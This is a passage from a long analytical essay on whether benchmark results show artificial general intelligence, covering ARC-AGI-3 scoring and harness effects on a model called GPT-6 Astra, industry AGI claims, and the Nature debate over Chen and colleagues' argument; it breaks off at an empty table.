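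A single score also leaves out some differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component of benchmark scores, much weaker than general capability and of borderline statistical significance. Models that rank high on it are relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and mathematics, a profile the title associates with Anthropic's Claude models. For someone choosing a bookkeeping agent, this component might matter more than a few points on the main scale.

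The index would make a poor threshold for AGI. Two AI models set its scale, and no score on it represents human performance. The distances between scores are also partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 doesn't necessarily reflect the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Epoch AI itself, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes combining benchmarks this way as "just an early attempt".

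### Abilities outside the tests

A defender of the common factor could say that none of this matters much if the factor is real. We expect a person who does well on 20 varied tests to do well on a 21st, and the correlations between benchmarks seem to justify expecting the same of a model.

Correlations between test scores describe how models differ, not how good any of them is. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on one test would leave its correlations with the other tests unchanged. If every model scores zero on a test, there are no differences to analyse, so the test contributes nothing to the common factor. For example, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but both scored 0% for storing new memories, so inferring GPT-5's memory from its index value would have given the wrong answer.

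A common factor also doesn't have to be a general ability to learn or reason. Large towns tend to have more libraries, swimming pools and museums than small ones, so the counts of these share a strong common factor, which is mostly population. A town that scores high on this factor wouldn't necessarily have a harbour.

Krakauer gives several reasons why AI models' scores on different tests might rise together. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on much of the same text, and work towards the same well-known benchmarks. A company with more money and better data can raise its models' scores on all the popular tests at once without giving them an ability that none of those tests requires.

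We can infer a wide range of a person's abilities from a few tests because psychologists have tested huge numbers of people on almost every ability they could think of, and different sets of tests produce nearly identical estimates of g. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI models, and the best models still mostly fail the freelance projects, which is a reason not to assume that the same inference works for them.

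Models that score well on a combined index can still fail a new test. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported that models near the top of Epoch AI's index, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored under 1% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3, which human players could solve completely. Later models have done far better, but in February 2026 nobody could have predicted from the index that its leading models would score almost nothing on games that people can work out without instructions.

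The index still helps predict which of two models will do better on a new test, especially if the gap between them is large. To estimate the actual score, a forecaster also needs to know how difficult the test is for AI models, and the only reliable way to find out is to run some of them on it.

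## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the games in ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the leading models had scored under 1%, and OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". The benchmark's designers built it to detect a lack of generality that other benchmarks miss, so passing it should be stronger evidence of generality than passing MMLU, but they do not claim that Astra is AGI.

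### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task with built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose two people learn to play a card game equally well, one after five hands and the other after five thousand. By his definition, the quick learner is more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game. A fair comparison has to account for what each learner knew at the start, how much practice each had, and how far the new task differs from familiar ones.

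Such a test must use tasks that the system has not practised and that require only knowledge all test-takers share. Chollet concludes that a machine's skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A bookkeeper with 30 years' experience may pick up new software slowly and still do the job better than a beginner who learns it quickly.

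The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, follows his view and defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had every human skill but learned slowly would be AGI in the ordinary sense, though not under this definition.

### The first two versions

Chollet's original test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second (such as changing the colour of every enclosed area), and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle is different, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

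The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how AI systems improved on the benchmark's two earlier versions. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Larger language models brought little improvement for years. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. That year's contest winner scored 24%, but commercial reasoning models soon improved on this version too.

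The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta. ARC puzzles assign these colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, whether or not Google intended this.

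A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. Keeping the test questions private therefore protects a benchmark only if they also differ in kind from the public examples.

### Learning a game without instructions

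ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the private games different from the public ones. They also made the games turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

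ARC Prize describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Someone who sees only coloured cells would have to discover that for herself, roughly in these steps:

1. Press the keys and watch what moves, to find out which cells represent her.
2. Learn which cells block her way and what ends the level.
3. Recognize that some shapes are guards, and find out what happens when she meets one.
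4. Notice that other shapes move, and work out their routes well enough to predict them.
5. Plan a path that takes the walls, the guards and the patrols into account together.

Astra's work on tu93 progressed similarly. In a separate experiment that let it write and run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others for combat and the patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen.

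The score depends on how many moves a system needs. For each level, ARC Prize compares the system's count, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. Up to the human standard, the score for the level is

(h / a)².

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, it scores

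(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

This is more than the 25% it would get for finishing the whole game in twice as many moves. A middling score could therefore come from a slow player or from one that fails to work out the later levels.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an ordinary person would not score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set, which is easier than the private sets. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the selection rule makes an average well below 100% likely.

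The table shows scores on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. All the scores come from ARC Prize's own minimal harness.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Between launch and July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

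### One model with two scores

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each time, using a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

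When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
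|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both are measured at maximum effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

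The right figure for comparing Astra with other models is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the results came from different harnesses. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in a few months.

The Provider Adapter result is more informative about whether Astra can learn these games as efficiently as people, who do not forget their reasoning after each move. In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, described this result, from a run that preserved reasoning, as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But if the average tester really scored 48% on easier games, Astra's 62.7%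 score doesn't show that it is worse than an ordinary person.

Part of a model's score can come from its harness, which is a problem when the harness contains a strategy for the games. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built such a harness while looking at a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The second harness used with Astra, the Provider Adapter, contains no such strategy, and any developer can use the same memory features. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness too. That is a reasonable condition for comparing companies' models, but an odd one for deciding what a system can do, since customers can use Astra with its memory switched on.

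A good harness may also have brought an older model to the same level. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The developer is describing its own product, and the score would mean much less if it came from the public games, where a program published by the ARC Prize Foundation scores 100% just by replaying human moves. But if the result holds for hidden games, a definition based on this score would have made Opus 5 an AGI when it came out in July.

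### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his claim at a press briefing on launch day. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said that people might later date AGI's arrival to around this model, and left users to decide whether it qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Fortune (2026) reports that he thought Astra's ability to operate a computer might mark the start of the AGI era.

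Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he gave before the announcement. He said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that he had once expected a single moment everyone would recognize.

His colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that about a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite at AGI, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said it was 80% of the way there. The commentary takes such disagreement as a sign that AGI has not arrived, but it may only reflect different definitions, as with forecasters.

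Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was more categorical, writing "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September and congratulating OpenAI. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Nobody can check the claim without a definition, though his financial interest doesn't make it false.

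ARC Prize called Astra's results "a major milestone" but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It explained that its games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. He expected researchers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

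### Astra and other proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a test or threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The table combines the paper's entries for two older tests with the benchmark results that the paper lists for Astra.

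| Test | What it examines | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing test) | Conversation like a human's | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something the designers cannot explain from the system's design | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
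| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialist academic questions | 57.2% |

Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two benchmarks for agents. Most of these figures come from OpenAI. They show that Astra is excellent at mathematics and much less reliable at computer work, but we can't tell how far it falls short of a person without human scores on the same tasks.

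Results from other models are only indirect evidence about Astra, as with Mollick's three passes on the first Metaculus question. The AGI Society applies this principle to OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. An unreleased model produced the proof and Astra helped verify it, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

The society also lists tests of robots and of paid work, such as Nils Nilsson's employment test, which would judge a machine by whether it could do the jobs people do. The nearest evidence for this test comes from the Remote Labor Index, where Astra still fails most of the freelance projects.

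Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and proposed that succeeding at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks when he rejected Huang's claim.

### Forrester's earlier definition

The research firm Forrester reached the opposite conclusion using a definition it had published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expected four stages of AGI, the lowest of which, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. It says Astra now meets the criteria for this stage, though "just barely" on two of the three abilities.

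- For tools, Forrester points out that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3.
- For learning, it says that Astra noticed gaps in its knowledge and refined its actions, but that what it learned disappeared at the end of the run.
- For collaboration, it says that models can clarify a goal through conversation, if unreliably. They do not adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague would.

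Forrester deserves credit for committing itself in advance. However, it presents the libraries as part of the run that scored 62.7%, whereas Astra wrote them in the separate experiment with code tools. More importantly, its lowest stage requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. This is hard to reconcile with its main definition, which requires goals across domains, and falls far below the ordinary notion of AGI. A bookkeeping assistant that needed constant checking and forgot what it learned each day could qualify. Astra may well meet Forrester's criteria, but they are too weak to show that it is AGI.

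### What a pass on ARC-AGI-3 shows

When models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, they showed a weakness, because people could learn the games but the models could not, at least in that harness. Astra's success removes this reason for denying that it is general, but Astra could still have weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't test.

Astra's result is still substantial evidence. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than people do. It now says this was wrong for frontier models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Learning unfamiliar accounting software halfway through the month, a task Barnett's criteria barely cover, requires similar exploration, so the result should make us more confident that Astra could do it.

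The main doubt is how far the ability extends beyond these games. They all use the same kind of grid and controls, and successful human attempts took a median of about eight minutes. A developer could train a model on thousands of artificial games in this format, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

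If Astra had become far better at learning in general, we would expect a clearer improvement on other tests. According to TNW, it scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use at launch, the same as the model it replaced. It improved on long knowledge tasks and got worse on some others, including tests of long documents. However, an average can hide a real gain in learning ability, and the index may contain few tasks that require learning.

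The ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't fully match Chollet's definition. It counts moves within a game, but not the reasoning between them or the training beforehand. Chollet's definition takes account of prior knowledge and experience, and Astra has had vastly more text to learn from than any person. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, similarly argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. The benchmark's designers answer that prior reading is little help in a game that resembles nothing before it, but this holds only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

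### Whether the goalposts moved

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. It cites Marcus, who helped write the ten-part definition behind the AGI Score and then responded to Astra with his separate list of ten tasks, some of which Forrester considers superhuman. Musser writes that in the past the field redefined intelligence after advances such as chess programs and chatbots, to keep machines and humans apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were already AGI because they were general, though not very capable.

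In 2019, Chollet rejected the charge that people change their standard for intelligence when they deny that a chess machine is intelligent. He argued that the machine's designers had shown intelligence, not the machine.

This defence is harder to use for ARC-AGI-3, because Chollet made an exception for tasks that consist of learning a broad range of new tasks, and the games were meant to be that kind of task. The foundation can still argue that games in one format do not cover a broad enough range. It had expressed similar caution before it saw Astra's score. Its April paper called the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target" that would require new tests. Before the games came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described them as a way of identifying what was still needed for AGI. The foundation has also kept the same definition of AGI while changing its tests. So ARC Prize did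 not change its standard for AGI when it declined to call Astra AGI.

If every solved test leads to a harder one, OpenAI and Nvidia can fairly ask what result would satisfy the foundation. A sensible stopping point would be when designers can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and AI systems don't. So far the series has met that standard, with every game tested on members of the public.

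ARC Prize may depart from the standard of ordinary human ability. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors. These abilities are important to measure, but most people have never made a significant innovation and could not design a better AI model. If the foundation refused to call a system AGI because the system failed such a test, it would be demanding more than ordinary human ability, and Forrester's accusation would be justified. It would be fairer to keep looking, as Walsh does, for something an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

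## The dispute in Nature over whether test results already show AGI

On 2 February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released Astra, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four academics at the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued that AI systems already had general intelligence. Unlike Jensen Huang, they gave a definition and answered objections, so critics could say exactly where they disagreed.

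The claim was older. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had compared recent AI models with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945.

### The definition and the cascade

Chen and colleagues start by informally defining general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", according to excerpts from their essay in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The word "almost" makes this a lower standard than requiring a system to do every intellectual task a human can. A system needs both breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

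They do not say how much breadth and depth is enough, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic. They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every ability, a humanlike design, or superhuman performance. For example, nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

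They call their three tiers of evidence a cascade. The table combines Erika Johnson's account, written for the authors' university, with ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*.

| Tier | Examples of evidence | Verdict of Chen and colleagues on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Passing school exams, adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Met |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results at international olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, complex programming, dozens of languages | Met |
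| Superhuman level | Revolutionary discoveries, consistently beating leading experts in many fields | Not required, because hardly any human meets it |

Relying on clear cases is reasonable, since we can recognize a tall person without agreeing on a minimum height. It works less well when something resembles different clear cases in different respects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman abilities in others, and they reject the idea that it advances along a single scale towards human level.

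This is a problem for the cascade because its tiers rank tasks by how hard they are for people. We can assume that a human olympiad medallist can read a clock, but the best model on ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. A system that reaches the expert tier may therefore still lack abilities that almost every adult has.

### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues base their central inference on how we judge other people. We infer that a colleague understands her work from her conversation and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head, and we grow more confident as evidence accumulates. They think machines should be judged by the same standard, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

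The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, replies that the inference should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. We can normally tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He thinks it is similarly relevant that engineers built language models, which did not grow up or go to school.

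Probability theory makes the point more precise. Let G mean that a system has general intelligence, and let B be some behaviour, such as passing a law exam. Then

odds of G after seeing B = odds of G before × P(B | G) / P(B | not G).

If 90% of law students with general intelligence would pass the exam, compared with 1% of those without it, a pass multiplies the odds that a student has general intelligence by 90. If a machine trained on an enormous amount of legal text would pass 90% of the time with general intelligence and 45% of the time without it, a pass only doubles the odds. These figures are invented, but they show that the same score can justify different conclusions about two test-takers, even under the same standard of evidence. Sühr and colleagues' condition of measurement invariance addresses the same problem.

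The argument from behaviour is stronger when training data can't easily explain the behaviour. According to ZDNet Korea, Chen and colleagues offer evidence of this kind, pointing out that models have solved new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training a model on code improves its reasoning in other fields.

Maudlin also makes a more radical objection, which philosophers have long used against the Turing test. In principle, a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to everything a judge might type. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. This does show that intelligence and behaviour are different things. It gives us little reason to distrust behaviour in practice, however, because nobody could build the table. If a judge types 100 words from a vocabulary of only 1,000, the number of possible inputs is

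1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰,

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well must do something more economical than storing every reply. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Replies to the main objections

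Chen and colleagues examine ten objections. They argue that each one is based either on a criterion that isn't necessary for general intelligence or on a standard that people also fail to meet.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine their training text | They solve new problems, and skills carry over from one field to another |
| They have no model of the world | They can predict that a glass dropped on tiles will break and a pillow won't |
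| They understand only words | Recent models also learn from images and other kinds of data |
| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and cognitive biases |

The last reply is incomplete. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her knowledge is limited, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* found that models differ greatly in how well they can identify the limits of their knowledge.

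On agency, Chen and colleagues accept that models do not form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user asks. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when consulted, and think the Oracle would be intelligent even if it never initiated anything. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks they dismiss the objection much too quickly. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively.

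The oracle is a good answer to the demand that a system have its own goals, since an accountant who does only what her clients ask is no less intelligent for it. But keeping a company's books for a month is a cognitive task that involves setting many smaller goals. A defender could say that the owner might ask the oracle every morning what to do next, and that if every answer were right, the books would be right too. Only a trial can show whether a model's answers stay right for a month, and Claude's did not stay right when it ran Anthropic's shop in 2025.

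Chen and colleagues regard the demand that an intelligent system have a body as a bias in favour of humans. They say that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story objects that their own definition refers to what humans can do, so if controlling a body is a cognitive ability, the alien might be intelligent but still fail the definition.

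Their conclusion seems right for tasks done at a computer, even if the charge of bias is unfair. Hawking is a weaker example than the alien, because he had a body and moved around in it when he was young. Conner suggests that a body matters because it lets a system act and adapt to the results. An agent can get some of that feedback by running a program and reading the error messages.

The reply about learning is less convincing. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess strength, but an employer also needs to know how quickly a new bookkeeper will learn next year's software. The reply also covers only slow learning, not the separate problem of storing new memories, for which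 GPT-5 scored 0% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Even if each reply answers its own objection, the replies together may not show that the models have general intelligence. One commenter compares the models to people with neurological conditions, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and doubts that these conditions rule out general intelligence, but no human example has all the models' weaknesses at once. If each of the ten objections identified a real weakness that put a different 3% of human cognitive tasks out of reach, the system would fail 30% of the tasks and could hardly do "almost all" of them.

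### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short response in Nature. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse good results on individual, often well-known tasks with the flexibility to handle new ones. They accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on benchmarks, but argue that doing well on benchmarks does not show general intelligence, because developers train models on the tests or on similar material.

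They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing, but their answers became unstable after minor changes to the questions. We would worry about a doctor who gave the right diagnosis without seeing the relevant information, because she must have relied on something other than the patient's condition.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about AI's ability because it is a forecast, and because firms may be slow to adopt a system that could already do the work.

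ARC-AGI-3 was a better test of both sides' claims. In March 2026, a month after the essay, the leading models scored under 1%, which looked like the failure on novel tasks that the critics had described, even if the harness was partly responsible. Anyone who counted those scores as evidence against general intelligence should count Astra's success in September as evidence that Astra has it. That success doesn't show that Chen and colleagues were right about the models available in February.

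Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people in general. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

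Both examples are good reasons to distrust a narrow test, but not to stop judging by behaviour, because researchers found the differences by looking at more behaviour. The models' misplaced confidence, for example, showed up in the answers they gave when the evidence was poor.

### What the cascade can support

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they revised after the essay appeared, that each tier of the cascade must measure the ability that Chen and colleagues take it to measure. They also doubt that the tiers measure one property. A conversation, a mathematics olympiad and a programming task may depend on quite different abilities. If so, passing all three does not provide cumulative evidence for a single property.

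The amount of evidence in a cascade also depends on whether its tests can fail for the same reason. If ten tests were independent and each doubled the odds that a system is general, passing all ten would multiply the odds by

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

But if one explanation, such as huge amounts of similar training material, accounts for all ten passes, they provide barely more evidence than one pass, and the odds might rise little more than twofold. The real figure for the essay's evidence must lie between the two, but nobody knows where.

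Subasioglu and Subasioglu consider another argument stronger. An adult who has never studied virology will fail a virology exam, but this doesn't count against her intelligence. Exam scores mix the capacity to learn with exposure to the material, and outsiders can't measure a language model's exposure. They call this a structural problem that a better benchmark can't fix. That overstates the problem, because researchers can reduce exposure even if they can't eliminate it, as Scale AI did by writing new school mathematics problems.

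*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues against treating rising scores as evidence of general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't assess all its structural requirements. Such arguments undermine evidence for general intelligence but don't provide evidence against it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) accepts this limit, even though it argues that no machine will ever achieve AGI. It concludes only that the faults in SWE-bench Verified prevent the benchmark from showing that models have the ability it tests, not that models lack it.

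### Whether any behaviour could settle the matter

Some philosophers think that better tests would not help. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that defining intelligence as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are the tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would not distinguish it from pyrite.

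Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The gold comparison is more interesting, because a miner can tell gold from pyrite by weighing the sample, since gold is nearly four times as dense. If AI were like pyrite, some further test ought to reveal it, and critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues are looking for one.

Feser doesn't think such a test is necessary. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know it isn't real magic, because the magician uses ordinary methods such as sleight of hand. He says we likewise know that computers process symbols according to their physical properties and never grasp what the symbols mean. He takes a program's confusion as a sign that it doesn't understand, but successes can't count against his view, because he says developers who fix the problem have only made the simulation more convincing.

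One of his readers asks whether there is anything specific that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. If there is, people can test his view. Otherwise, he may still be right about understanding, but his argument has no bearing on whether a system can do a bookkeeper's job or any other intellectual task.

In a later reply in Nature, the letter *AI and the human mind*, published on 9 April, Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds are black boxes but language models are not. Scientists do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. In Vannacci's view, statistical prediction of the next word or word fragment is already a sufficient explanation for what language models do. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer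 version in Italian, adds that a system can be enormously complex without being mysterious.

We know much more about how a language model came to exist than about how a brain works, but "predicting the next word" describes only the task a model trained on, not how it does the task. Predicting the last line of a new proof might require working through the mathematics. Bergen, one of the four authors, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

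Vannacci's test requires behaviour that a system's mechanism does not explain. No computer could pass it, because everything a computer does follows from its program and inputs, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. People would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, though they would be no less intelligent than before.

### Which humans set the standard

Chen argues that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that no individual knows everything or can solve every problem. He says that if individual people have general intelligence, current models do too. He is right that a requirement can be unfair. If general intelligence required the ability to do every intellectual task that some human can do, no person would have it, because nobody is at once a surgeon, a translator and a research mathematician.

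Whether that makes the rule unfair depends on what people use it for. As a test of whether something has general intelligence at all, it gives the absurd result that no person does. But a forecaster who wants to know when one system could do all the intellectual work of a society of specialists may need a rule that covers what all the specialists can do, even though each specialist would fail it.

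The expert tier of the cascade is an odd compromise between these standards. Requiring an olympiad medal excludes nearly everybody, but the tier doesn't check whether a system can remember last week's instructions, which almost every adult can do. A standard can therefore be too hard for most people and still not test abilities that matter for generality.

A fairer comparison with individuals would include what they can learn. Few adults could do the furniture company's accounts tomorrow, but many could after a year's training. Similarly, an ordinary person would fail nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index today, so Astra's failures on most of them do not show that it is less general than that person. Testing this would require giving the system and several people the same unfamiliar job, with the same instruction and practice time.

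### The word and the ability

Part of the dispute is about the definition of AGI and would remain even if everyone agreed about what models can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones. Early definitions did emphasize unfamiliar tasks. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula judges an agent entirely by the rewards it obtains. That definition gives a reason to test systems more widely, but no reason to look beyond their behaviour.

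*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes that the essay moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use interchangeably with superintelligence. Readers may therefore think its conclusion is much stronger than it is. The post describes human-level intelligence as a mix of abilities, so the answer to the question in the essay's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, apart from the statistical factor g. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence because they consider it too remote from most discussions of AI. Krakauer is surprised that AI researchers have argued about the term largely without consulting the psychologists who already had a definition.

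The rest of the dispute is about ability, and evidence can change it. The table lists what would count against each position.

| Position | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
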